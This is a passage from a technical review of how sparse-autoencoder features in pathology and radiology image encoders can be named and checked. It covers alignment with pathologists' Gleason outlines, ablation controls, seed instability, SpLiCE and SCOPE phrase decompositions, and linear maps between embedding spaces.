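Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $w_{cj}$ its weight, $b_c$ an offset, and $\sigma$ a function that maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The gate $g_{cj}$ runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open) and controls whether the classifier for morphology $c$ can use feature $j$. If two of the three readers outlined cribriform glands at a token, the target is 2/3.

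Training adjusts the gates, the weights and the SAE together to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = U_{cores} + U_{biopsies} + 4\,\mathrm{BCE}(p, v) + 3\,\frac{G}{9 \times 2048}$$

The two $U$ terms are the shares of variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct on the cores and on the original biopsies, and they keep the dictionary faithful to the encoder. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is smallest when the prediction $p$ equals the readers' share $v$. $G$ is the expected number of open gates. Each open gate adds about 0.00016 to the loss, so a gate stays open only if its feature improves the predictions enough to offset that increase. Gates start with a 90% chance of being open, and training closes nearly all of them.

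A feature joins the set for a morphology if its gate ends above 0.5. The team left out compressed glands, glomeruloid glands and single cells, because two or more readers agreed on at most 1,362 tokens for each, about 1.4 square millimetres of tissue. The sets for the other six morphologies have 89 entries in total. Some features belong to more than one set, so there are 69 different named features.

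These names are less specific than those from panels. The 24 features in the cribriform set share one name, and the outlines don't show how they differ. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes the same splitting of one concept across several features, and scores groups of features against each annotated concept. That method leaves the dictionary unchanged, so a low score can show that the SAE has no good features for a concept. Alignment doesn't show this, because training can move the features towards the outlines.

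Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, applied a similar procedure to the language model GPT-2, reserving one feature for each concept. They caution that the neat match between features and concepts comes from the supervised training and need not reflect how the model organises the information. The same caution applies to UNI2-h. Its embeddings contain enough information to locate cribriform glands, but the encoder may not represent them as a separate concept.

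Software can annotate everyday photographs. *Concept-SAE* (2025) uses a vision-language model to detect whether a concept is present and a segmentation model to outline it. This works only if those models already recognise the concept, and general models do badly on stained tissue.

### Do the features find what pathologists outlined?

Zafeiriou and colleagues map a morphology by adding up the scaled activations of its features at each token, without any further network. They tested each map on cores from groups of readers whose outlines were not used to align that map. They counted a token as positive if at least two of its three readers had marked it. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the map ranks a random positive token above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The last column gives the number of features that follow their own morphology more closely than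 any other.

| Morphology | Gleason pattern | Features in set | AUROC | Range over seven training runs | Features that follow it most closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cords | 5 | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 | 14 |
| Solid groups | 5 | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 | 3 |
| Well-formed glands | 3 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 | 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 4 | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 4 | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 | 10 |
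| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 | 1 |

At least one reader marked poorly formed glands on 729 of the 1,015 cores, more than any other morphology, so a lack of examples doesn't explain their low score. Mittmann and colleagues trained a segmentation network on the same outlines without an SAE, and it also did worst on these glands, apart from the rarest classes, with an accuracy of 44.4%. The difficulty therefore probably comes more from the tissue or the outlines than from the dictionary.

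Comedonecrosis is rare, and readers seldom agreed on where it was. According to Mittmann and colleagues, a single reader accounted for at least 88% of the pixels that anyone labelled comedonecrosis. On 55% of those pixels, at least one reader chose "solid groups". The alignment therefore had few clear examples of comedonecrosis. It produced a set of five features, most of which also appear in the set for cords. Only one of the five follows comedonecrosis more closely than any other label, so the name is misleading for the other four.

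The cribriform map also worked on SICAPv2, a collection of biopsy images from another hospital whose cribriform labels the team had not used in training. Its AUROC was 0.849 on all test images. A map that only detects high-grade cancer could also score well on these images, and this map may have learned to do that because the readers tended to outline inside graded areas. Among pattern 4 images alone, where the map has to separate cribriform glands from other pattern 4 tissue, its AUROC was 0.789. The test images come from only 21 patients, and the 95% interval for the pattern 4 result is 0.629 to 0.963. The map therefore seems to detect more than the grade, though it's unclear how much more. A network trained on the same outlines with the full embeddings scored 0.822 on all images and 0.746 on pattern 4 images, so using a plain sum of features did not measurably reduce performance.

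For pattern 5, the team combined the three relevant maps by taking the highest value at each token. On 101 cores that no part of the system had seen, the combined map reached AUROCs of 0.846 to 0.919 against six pathologists. These cores come from a collection that also supplied some of the alignment cores, so this is an easier test than the one on SICAPv2.

### Does the grade depend on the named features?

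A separate grading ensemble of five networks, trained on the biopsy slides, uses all 2,048 activations to assign Gleason patterns to tokens. In a matched comparison on 506 test slides, a single network using the sparse features agreed slightly better with the slide grades than one using the original embeddings, but it was slightly worse at marking where each pattern was.

Zafeiriou and colleagues then set the named features for one pattern to zero and counted how many tokens the network still assigned to that pattern. As a control, on 100 of the slides, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each the same size as the named set and active about as often.

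| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in calls, all 506 slides | Change in calls, 100 slides | Range for 20 random sets, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The control rules out the possibility that removing any few dozen frequently active features would break the network. It is weaker evidence that the named features matter more than other tumour features, because a random feature can be active as often as a named one but mostly on connective tissue, where removing it hardly affects a tumour grade. Sets drawn only from unnamed features that are active on tumours would be a stricter control.

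The 97.6% result for pattern 3 is also less surprising than it seems. Well-formed glands nearly define pattern 3, and the readers outlined them mostly inside areas already marked as pattern 3. Removing the features for these glands therefore removes most of what distinguishes the pattern. The network then often assigned the tissue a higher grade, and pattern 4 calls rose by 52%.

A misleading feature label can also distort the interpretation of a removal experiment. Switching off the five comedonecrosis features cut pattern 5 calls by 65%, but most of these features also belong to the cord set, so the drop probably has more to do with cords than with dead tissue.

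Half of the pattern 4 calls survived, and Zafeiriou and colleagues give two related reasons. Pattern 4 covers the widest range of structures, including glomeruloid glands, which have no set of their own, so part of the evidence for it lies in unnamed features. The penalty on gates probably contributes too. If two features carry much the same information about cribriform glands, the classifier can reduce its penalty by using only one, which leaves the other unnamed. The grading network has no such penalty, so it can use both, and the second still supports a pattern 4 call after the first is removed.

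A map can also show evidence that the grading network fails to use. On 143 cores, the pattern 5 map scored at least 0.915 against every pathologist who had marked pattern 5, while the network scored at most 0.689. The comparison favours the map, because its features were aligned on tissue cores while the network was trained on biopsies. But both use the same activations, so a convincing map next to a grade isn't enough to explain the grade without a removal test showing that the two are connected.

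### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on language models with the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared on a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B with a larger dictionary. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a convincing panel doesn't show that a feature would reappear in another run.

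For example, suppose that embeddings fill a plane evenly and an SAE has four features for them, two of which can be active at once. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) reconstruct every embedding exactly, but so do the same four directions rotated by any angle. The starting weights determine which set training produces, so the individual features differ from run to run even though they span the same plane.

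Something similar seems to happen in real dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features covered much the same region of the embedding space each time, even though their individual directions changed. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions.

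These results concern language models, but vision models have the same problem. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of SAE on two vision and two language models. They suspect that part of the instability comes from the SAE's encoder, which estimates all activations in a single step. Their alternative solves a small optimisation problem for each input, and its dictionaries were on average 17.6% more consistent across seeds than those of the six SAEs. In artificial data with known directions, a TopK SAE recovered 3,072 directions almost perfectly but largely failed with 12,288. The small dictionary in the Gleason study may therefore be more stable than most.

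Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated their alignment seven times. Four runs began from the same pretrained SAE, so they test only the alignment. The other three Gleason runs used independently trained SAEs and are the better test of stability. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that one proposed cure for seed dependence had appeared stable because its runs started from identical dictionaries. Across all seven runs, the AUROC of five maps varied by less than 0.01, and only comedonecrosis was unstable.

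This is good evidence that the maps don't depend on one particular dictionary. The features may still differ between runs, because each map is a sum over a set of features, and different features can add up to nearly the same map. Every run also uses the same outlines, which pull each dictionary towards the same targets. Annotation therefore fixed the meaning of the five sums, but not necessarily that of each feature in them. The removal percentages come from one alignment, and another run might divide the pattern 4 evidence differently between named and unnamed features.

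### Choosing a feature with slide labels

Outlines from three pathologists per core are expensive, while hospitals often already know whether a slide contains cancer. Tamura, Zhang and colleagues, in *Patch-level phenotype identification via weakly supervised neuron selection in sparse autoencoders*, use only this label to choose a feature, and leave the dictionary as it is. For each slide, they record the highest activation of every feature on any tile. They then compare slides with and without tumour using Welch's t-test:

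$$t_j = \frac{\bar{a}^{+}_j - \bar{a}^{-}_j}{\sqrt{s^2_{+,j}/n_{+} + s^2_{-,j}/n_{-}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between feature $j$'s average activations in the two groups. The denominator measures how much that difference would vary by chance, given the variances $s^2$ and the numbers of slides $n$. The feature with the most significant difference becomes the tumour feature.

On Camelyon16, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients, the chosen feature marked tumour areas with a Dice score of 0.61. Dice is twice the overlap between two areas divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 means a perfect match. The best of four methods based on attention, the weights that a slide classifier gives to its tiles, reached 0.56. Using CONCH, the pathology image-text model, to compare tiles directly with a phrase gave 0.16. On prostate slides from two hospitals combined, the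 feature scored 0.57 and the best attention method scored 0.58. The method still relied on some detailed annotation, because the team used tile labels to set the activation threshold above which a tile counts as tumour.

The single feature separated tumour from normal tiles when the SAE used CONCH embeddings, but not when it used embeddings from UNI, which learned without text. Tamura and colleagues suggest that training on captions had already organised CONCH's embeddings around diagnostic terms. UNI's embeddings do contain the tumour signal, since a simple slide classifier built on them reached a median AUROC of 0.9988. The SAE may have split that signal across several features, none of which was enough alone. Choosing a small set of features, as the Gleason study does, might have separated the tiles with UNI too.

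Slide labels also give coarse names. A "tumour" label doesn't distinguish cribriform glands from fused ones, and the test will select anything that differs between the two groups of slides, even if it isn't the tumour.

### Concepts that nobody has outlined

The alignment names only 69 of the 2,048 features in the Gleason dictionary, but these account for a median of 42% of the total activation on tumour tokens, compared with 12% on other tissue. Many of the unnamed features probably respond to ordinary things that the annotators had no reason to outline. The biopsy slides already come with masks for connective tissue and benign glands, so the same procedure could name some of these features without further work by experts.

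Experts can't annotate a pattern they haven't yet recognised. Zafeiriou and colleagues gave the grading network the unnamed features as well, so that it could use evidence the annotations don't cover. Mittmann and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the outlined morphologies and derive the Gleason pattern from them alone. On cores, it marked the patterns about as well as a network trained on them directly, with a Dice score of 0.713 compared with 0.691. The familiar morphologies may therefore be nearly sufficient for grading, and the surviving pattern 4 calls may depend mostly on additional features that represent known structures.

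Researchers could test that guess by removing the unnamed features in small groups until the remaining pattern 4 calls disappear, then showing pathologists the tiles that most strongly activate the features responsible. If the tiles show ordinary cribriform or glomeruloid glands, the gap is in the annotations. If the pathologists agree that the tiles belong together but have no term for them, outlining more examples of the existing morphologies won't help.

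## Can an image-text model trained on a field's own captions supply the names?

Pathologists need many hours to outline glands for an interpretability study, but they have already described many tissue images, mostly for teaching and publishing. A domain vision-language model learns from those descriptions. It can then estimate how well a phrase such as "perinuclear halo" (a clear ring around the nucleus) fits a new image, without further annotation. It might therefore replace the expert who names features from panels, at least for encoders that share an embedding space with text.

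### Where the captions come from

Quilt-1M, a collection of about a million pathology image-text pairs, comes from teaching videos in which experienced pathologists describe what is on the screen. *LanGuSTE* (2025) reports that the makers of Patho-CLIP, a newer model, added textbooks and collected 3.5 million pairs. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists research papers and medical Twitter as further sources. Models often share data, so two models that agree on a name may have learned it from the same captions. For example, *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) records that KEEP, another pathology model, learned from Quilt-1M and from the collection behind PLIP.

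Teachers and authors caption images to make a point, often the diagnosis. A model trained on such captions can learn to match tissue to "lobular carcinoma" but match it less reliably to "single-file cords", the visible sign a pathologist would use to recognise that cancer.

In radiology, the text usually comes from the reports that radiologists write for each scan. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) first enriches the reports, then trains CLIP on pairs of images and reports. It also adds two classifiers to the image encoder, one for the disease and one for individual findings. Reports often omit normal and secondary findings, so a structure can be clearly visible on thousands of scans but rarely be mentioned.

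As in general CLIP, a phrase's score is the cosine between its embedding and the image's. For CT scans, *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2025) uses the template "CT scan showing ..." with 18 findings. It multiplies each cosine by a constant and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Each finding is scored separately, so all 18 scores can be low, whereas a ranking always puts one finding first.

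*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) does the same for tissue with CONCH. GPT-4o and pathologists chose the phrases while looking at sample patches, to ensure each concept was visible at that magnification. In a preliminary experiment, some phrases still failed to match the right patches, so the team added a step to filter them out. Choosing and checking phrases this way is practical with a few dozen phrases for a known diagnosis, but much harder when nobody knows in advance which phrases matter and the bank has to cover most of pathology.

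### Why the highest similarities mislead

Suppose a bank has three phrases with embeddings $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, and an image has embedding $x = (0.95, 0.03)$. The cosines with the image are about 1.00, 0.82 and 0.03. Phrase $b$ scores high because it points largely in the same direction as $a$, even though the image has almost nothing of what distinguishes $b$ from $a$. In a bank of a thousand phrases, dozens may score high for the same reason.

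SpLiCE, a method that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, developed for general CLIP, looks for a few phrases that together rebuild the image embedding. With phrase embeddings $c_k$ and weights $u_k$, a common form of the problem is

$$\min_{u \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_k u_k\,c_k \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k u_k$$

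With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best solution in the example gives $a$ a weight of 0.85 and the other phrases zero, which leaves (0.10, 0.03) of the image unexplained. Putting a little weight on $b$ would reduce the error term by 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.098 per unit of weight but raise the penalty by 0.1, so its weight stays at zero. Phrase $c$ would reduce the error term by only 0.03 per unit. The weight on $a$ is 0.85 instead of 0.95 because the penalty also shrinks nonzero weights.

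The margin for excluding $b$ is narrow. If the image embedding were (0.95, 0.04), $b$ would have a weight of about 0.01. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines how many phrases describe an image.

SpLiCE resembles an SAE whose dictionary consists of words and short phrases, so every entry has a name from the start. Bhalla and colleagues built the dictionary from 15,000 common words and two-word phrases in web captions. They allowed only positive weights, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning.

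The method assumes that concepts add up in the embedding. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet pictures in one frame and approximated the frame's embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The best weights were close to one half each, as expected if concepts add up, but the cosine similarity between the approximated and actual embeddings was only 0.76. Concepts therefore add up only roughly, and the description misses part of each embedding.

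The image and text embeddings of CLIP models also lie in separate regions of the shared space. Without a correction, SpLiCE would use much of its weight to bridge the distance between them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average phrase embedding from each phrase embedding.

### From a slide classifier to a written description

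In September 2026, Lazard and colleagues at Microsoft Research and partner institutions released SCOPE, which applies SpLiCE to classifiers of whole pathology slides. It produces a short description of the tissue patterns that separate one class of slides from another.

The team built its concept bank from the captions of Quilt-1M. A program extracted noun phrases and merged their variants, and a language model removed diagnoses and anything without a visible form. It kept terms such as "signet ring cell" but removed diagnoses such as "carcinoma" because an explanation that used them could simply repeat the class name. The team then merged near-synonyms and kept the 989 most frequent terms.

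PathGen-CLIP-L, a pathology image-text model, turns each tile of a slide into 768 numbers. The classifier gives tile $i$ an attention weight $a_i$ and adds the tile embeddings up into one slide embedding, $z = \sum_i a_i z_i$. SpLiCE then describes this pooled embedding with about 25 phrases. Since the classifier's last step is linear, its output, the log-odds $\ell$ of the class, splits into one term per phrase:

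$$\ell = \sum_k u_k\,(c_k \cdot w) + \rho + \beta$$

Here $w$ holds the classifier's weights, $\beta$ is its offset, and the remainder $\rho$ contains whatever the phrases don't capture. If "clear cytoplasm" has a weight of 0.3 on a slide and its direction has a dot product of 2 with $w$, the phrase adds 0.6 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the class by about 1.8.

Lazard and colleagues average these contributions over all slides and give the resulting list to GPT-5.2, which writes one to three sentences. For oligodendroglioma, a brain tumour, it described uniform round cells with clear halos and finely granular chromatin, close to the "fried-egg" look in textbooks.

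Pooling first saves a lot of computation. Decomposing all 12,040 tiles of an average slide takes an estimated 66.5 seconds on one processor thread, and decomposing the pooled embedding takes 5.5 milliseconds. But a pooled embedding doesn't keep the tiles' positions, so SCOPE can't describe how structures are arranged across the slide.

Removing the remainder lowered the classifiers' average AUROC from 0.95 to 0.93, but for a molecular subtype of breast cancer, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.86. A description built from the phrases alone therefore leaves out more of what the subtype classifier uses than it does for the average classifier.

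### How closely did the descriptions match known pathology?

Lazard and colleagues tested SCOPE on seven classification tasks in six organs, using slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. For the eleven classes with well-documented visible signs, the team gathered the signs from the literature, and a pathologist condensed them into a reference description of each class. GPT-5.2 judged the generated text against these descriptions. Precision is the share of claims in the generated text that match the reference, recall is the share of reference signs that the text covers, and F1 combines the two.

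| Method | What it describes | Phrases kept | Judge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | Nothing | As many as SCOPE passes on | 0.09 |
| Plain cosine similarity | Each tile | All 989 | 0.11 |
| Highest cosine similarities | Each tile | 25 | 0.31 |
| SpLiCE | Each tile | About 25 | 0.47 |
| SCOPE | Pooled slide embedding | About 25 | 0.50 |

Plain similarity did no better than chance. Keeping only the 25 highest similarities per tile produced more than half of the improvement from 0.11 to 0.47. SpLiCE improved on that mainly by raising recall, because it avoids filling the 25 places with near-copies of one phrase. The difference between SpLiCE on tiles and SCOPE could easily be due to chance.

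These results show that a classifier's accuracy is poor evidence that its concepts are named correctly. The version with plain similarity reached an average AUROC of 0.88 even though its explanations were no better than random phrases. A thousand wrongly named scores can together contain enough information to separate two tumour types. The results don't show that plain similarity also fails with a short list of phrases chosen for one diagnosis, like the one used in the earlier work with CONCH.

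A pathologist graded 47 of the generated texts by the same rules, and the resulting F1 scores correlated with the judge's at 0.87. The correlation is that high partly because the methods ranged from very bad to fairly good. The pathologist was somewhat stricter on the eleven SCOPE texts, with an average F1 of 0.44 compared with the judge's 0.52. The judge was a language model that had been instructed to match generously and had also written the texts. The pathologist's averages still ranked the methods in the same order, with 0.07 for plain similarity and 0.26 for SpLiCE on tiles, although the set of tasks differed slightly.

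A description loses precision when it mentions plausible features that the reference omits, so an F1 of 0.50 does not mean that half of each description is false. The reference for squamous lung cancer lists only keratinisation, squamous pearls and intercellular bridges. One graded SCOPE description included keratinisation and the bridges, but its precision was only 0.30 because it also included features such as necrosis and dividing cells, which these tumours can have.

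Other claims named features from the wrong organ. A text on clear-cell kidney cancer, for example, mentioned "mild acanthosis", a thickening of the skin's outer layer. The pathologist who reviewed the errors found that this kind was the most common. Some of these errors may come from the image-text model itself, which gives nearly identical embeddings to "clear nucleus" and "corps ronds", a type of abnormal skin cell.

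On slides from a second public collection, the descriptions of the two lung cancers stayed about as accurate. F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for the breast subtype and from 0.43 to 0.27 for a molecular type of colorectal cancer. The breast and colorectal cohorts are small, so they may not show all the signs in the reference.

### What sparse scores lose

For single concepts, SpLiCE's sparse scores are less accurate than plain cosine similarity. Lazard and colleagues chose 200 kidney-related terms and, for each, collected 200 patches whose captions mention the term and 200 whose captions do not. Cosine similarity separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.731, while SpLiCE averaged 0.582, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

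The method causes this loss because when 25 of 989 phrases receive a weight, the other 964 get exactly zero, even if some of them fit the image. If a phrase were active on 17% of the patches that show the concept and on 1% of the controls, its AUROC would be about 0.58, because most patches in both groups would tie at zero. Near-synonyms make the loss worse, since once "clear cytoplasm" has accounted for part of an embedding, "clear cell" may add too little to receive any weight.

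SpLiCE is more specific than plain cosine similarity. With plain similarity, an average of 83 phrases in the bank distinguished the patches for a given concept from the controls, and most of these phrases were probably wrong. With SpLiCE, the average fell to 1.9. Plain similarity to a single phrase is therefore better for finding every tile with clear cytoplasm, while SpLiCE's sparse weights are better for identifying which of a thousand phrases describes a feature.

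The patches in this test came from PathGen, a collection whose captions appear to be part of PathGen-CLIP-L's training data. Both AUROCs may be lower on images from other sources.

### The effect of captions and vocabulary

The choice of image-text model affected the explanations more than the classifications. SCOPE's F1 was 0.27 with MUSK in place of PathGen-CLIP-L and 0.22 with CONCH, although classifiers built on all three models had AUROCs above 0.86. Lazard and colleagues suspect that the captions explain the difference, because PathGen's describe visible detail while those of the other models tend towards diagnoses. PathGen's 1.6 million image-caption pairs were generated by AI models working together, so if Lazard and colleagues are right, the best names in this comparison depend a good deal on machine-written captions and may repeat their mistakes.

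*PathLang* (2026), a benchmark of pathology image-text models, also ranks PathGen-CLIP as one of the two best-aligned models on most of its datasets. Its results depend on how the diagnostic text is worded, which is a reason to try several wordings before trusting a name.

Enlarging the phrase bank from 97 to 423 phrases raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.48. F1 reached 0.50 with 989 phrases and was still 0.50 with 3,346. Adding the terms that the bank lacked for each class raised the average to 0.55. For liver cell cancer, which lacked seven terms, F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.72. The team took the missing terms from the reference descriptions, so this method can diagnose the bank but can't be used where the answer is unknown. The missing terms also show that Quilt-1M's million captions lack some standard pathology terms, or mention them too rarely to pass the frequency cut.

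### One phrase for every CT feature

SCOPE describes slides and classes, whereas Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) name the features of an SAE directly in *MEDCONCEPT*. They train the SAE only on embeddings from Merlin, an image-text model for three-dimensional CT scans that produces one embedding per abdominal scan. Their vocabulary comes from the Unified Medical Language System, a public collection of medical terms, with synonyms added by ChatGPT.

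Each SAE feature has a direction in Merlin's embedding space, which also contains embeddings of phrases. MedConcept compares this direction with every phrase embedding by cosine similarity and names the feature after the closest phrase. This method doesn't need example images, so it avoids the problem that the images that activate a feature most strongly share more than one property.

However, every feature receives exactly one phrase, no matter how poor the match, so even a random direction would get a name. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and an unrelated phrase is typically about 0.04 in size, but the best match among 989 unrelated phrases would reach about 0.12. A safer rule would name a feature only if its best cosine clearly exceeded what random directions achieve with the same vocabulary.

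Haque and colleagues checked the names against radiology reports. For each scan, they took the 25 most active features and asked MedGemma, a medical language model, whether the report supported each name, contradicted it or left it uncertain. On the 25,494 scans in Merlin Plus, the median share of supported names was about 30 to 35%. On the 9,262 scans in AbdomenAtlas 3.0, it was below 10%, and the median share of unsupported or contradicted names was above 80%.

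Haque and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to sparser reports. A name can correctly describe the scan and still count as unsupported if the radiologist had no reason to mention the structure. But the 30% may also overstate how well the method works, because a name like "liver" would fit almost any abdominal report. Comparing each scan's names with another patient's report would show whether it does. If the agreement hardly dropped, the names would carry little information about the individual scan.

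### The encoder that gets explained

Merlin and PathGen-CLIP-L were both trained with text, and naming their features does not make UNI2-h or Virchow2 any easier to interpret. SCOPE in effect replaces the encoder. This reduced performance only slightly on its seven tasks, where classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on PathGen-CLIP-L and 0.96 on Virchow2.

*Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of tumour recognition across humans and dogs, tested two encoders on the same 22,239 patches. The vision-only H-optimus-0 reached an AUROC of 0.850, while the text-aligned CPath-CLIP reached 0.712, or 0.783 with better use of text. The two encoders differ in more than their use of text, but the result shows that a text-aligned model may fail to separate images that a vision-only model separates well, in which case it can't supply a name for the difference.

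A researcher can also keep the vision-only encoder and use the aligned one as an interpreter. Lamane, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained classifiers to predict cancer survival from slides. In one version, the classifier used embeddings from the vision-only UNI2. They took the attention that it paid to each patch and scored the same patches against 25 pathology terms in CONCH's space:

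$$S_j = \sum_i a_i\, s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between patch $i$ and term $j$, and $a_i$ is the classifier's attention to the patch. They then correlated each $S_j$ with the predicted survival across patients. In kidney cancer, the UNI2 classifier ranked the terms almost identically to a classifier built on CONCH, with a correlation of 0.98. In breast cancer, the correlation was 0.31.

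These profiles depend only modestly on the classifier's attention weights. When Lamane and colleagues weighted all patches equally in the CONCH version, the same trends appeared, and attention strengthened the correlations by only 0.07 on average. Most of a profile therefore reflects which tissue patients with a good predicted outcome tend to have. This makes it useful for describing the cohort, but it does not identify the UNI2 features that the classifier relies on.

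Lamane and colleagues also replaced the image embeddings with similarities to the 25 terms, and the CONCH classifier predicted survival equally well on average. They take this as support for the vocabulary. But they scored each term separately with 22 templates, or 550 scores per patch, and SCOPE's comparison shows that such scores can predict well even when the names are wrong. With MUSK, the same replacement worked much worse, particularly in kidney cancer. MUSK had done slightly better than CONCH in SCOPE, so neither model is clearly better for interpretation.

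### Mapping one embedding space into another

To name a direction inside a vision-only encoder, researchers need to know where it would lie in an aligned space. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed that a linear map can do this surprisingly well for everyday photographs. They passed ImageNet's training pictures through a vision-only encoder $f_s$ and through CLIP's image encoder $f_t$, and fitted a matrix and an offset that predict one embedding from the other:

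$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \lVert W^{\top} f_s(x) + b - f_t(x) \rVert^2$$

Fitting the map requires images but no captions. Once it was fitted, phrases encoded by CLIP's text encoder could be used to classify the mapped embeddings. Vision-only transformers sorted pictures into 17 broad groups with 85% accuracy. Most of the mapped encoders did better than CLIP on colours. On handwritten digits, most were barely above chance, probably because training on ImageNet had not required them to tell digits apart.

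The map sends an SAE feature's direction $d$ to $W^{\top} d$ in the aligned space, because the offset $b$ shifts all embeddings equally. Researchers can then compare $W^{\top} d$ with phrase embeddings, preferably after applying the same correction for the distance between images and text that SpLiCE uses. In pathology, they can fit such a map from Virchow2 to CONCH or PathGen-CLIP-L using the millions of unlabelled tiles available.

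The map can misname features that the aligned encoder does not represent. If a pattern usually occurs beside dead tissue and no other feature accounts for the dead tissue, the fit will send the pattern's direction towards "necrosis". If other features do account for it, the mapped direction shrinks towards zero, but its cosine with a phrase can still be high because cosine ignores length. A mapped direction of (0.01, 0.002), for example, has a cosine of 0.98 with phrase $a$ from the earlier example. So a name obtained through a map should be reported with the length of the mapped direction and a check of how well the map predicts the aligned embedding on new tiles where the feature is active.

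It is uncertain how well such maps would work on tissue. *PRISM* (2026) compared pathology encoders by the 50 nearest neighbours each gives a tile. On three test sets, the overlap between any two encoders was low. On two others, the vision-only encoders UNI, GigaPath, H-Optimus-0 and Virchow2 formed a group with closely matching neighbours, which suggests mapping between vision-only models may be easier than mapping from them to a text-aligned one. A good linear map could still exist where overlap is low, because the map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the neighbours.

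*FFM-CP* (2026) fits a rotation between the embedding spaces of pathology models, using only the few labelled images of its task. The same rotation maps the text embeddings from one space to the other, but all of its models were already aligned with text. Kim and colleagues connected UNI, a vision-only model, to a text encoder using the anchors described earlier. However, their method needs image-text pairs, and its similarities to anchors are not a linear function of the embedding, so a feature's direction has no single counterpart on the text side. Both studies tested class names for whole images, and neither named individual features.

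Sharing an SAE between models is another way to connect them. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier methods that train several encoders' SAEs to use one common list of features. If Virchow2 and CONCH shared such a list, feature 300 would have a direction in each model's space, and phrases could name the direction in CONCH's. According to the paper, however, these methods align features only by their position in the list, and each model keeps its own version of the concept. The name could therefore fit CONCH's feature 300 better than Virchow2's.

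The Gleason features that Zafeiriou and colleagues aligned with pathologists' outlines would be a good test of a linear map, because they are directions in UNI2-h with known names. For example, 16 of them correspond to well-formed glands. A researcher could fit a map from the same layer of UNI2-h to an aligned pathology model, add any missing Gleason terms to SCOPE's bank of 989 phrases, send the directions through the map, and count how often the right term ranks first. The researcher should also send random directions through the map to show how high the best phrase scores when there is nothing to name.

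## Can a multimodal language model describe a feature from its strongest images?

A researcher without a good map into a text-aligned space can instead show the panel of example images to a multimodal language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The vision encoder and its SAE only determine which images go on the panel. The language model never receives an embedding, so the encoder needs no text alignment, and the answer can be any sentence instead of a phrase from a concept bank.

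However, the describing model needs knowledge of the field. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, used GPT-4o to describe features of MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They gave GPT-4o only the text from each case, because other researchers had questioned how reliably GPT-4 models interpret chest X-rays. The method also needs inputs that make sense as pictures, so nobody has shown that it works for encoders that process a satellite pixel's values over time.

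### Describing features of CT and MRI slices

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) worked with 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans, which come without reports. They trained SAEs on two encoders: BiomedParse, a biomedical model that returns 1,536 numbers per slice, and DINOv3, a general-purpose model trained without labels that returns 1,024. As a control, they also trained SAEs on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

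To choose which features to describe, the team scored each one using labels for 121 organs:

$$M = C \times \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log 121}\right)$$

$C$ measures how much the sets of organs overlap across the feature's ten strongest slices. For each pair of slices, it divides the number of shared organs by the number that appear in either slice, then averages over all pairs. If one slice shows the liver, spleen and stomach and another the liver, spleen and kidney, the pair scores 2/4. $H$ is the entropy of the organ counts, which is zero when only one organ appears and grows as the counts spread over more organs.

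This score favours parts of the body with few labelled organs. Ten slices that all show the same single organ score 1, while ten that all show the same twelve organs score only 0.48, even though the organs match just as well. The 100 highest-scoring features that the team used for each encoder are therefore probably among the easiest to describe.

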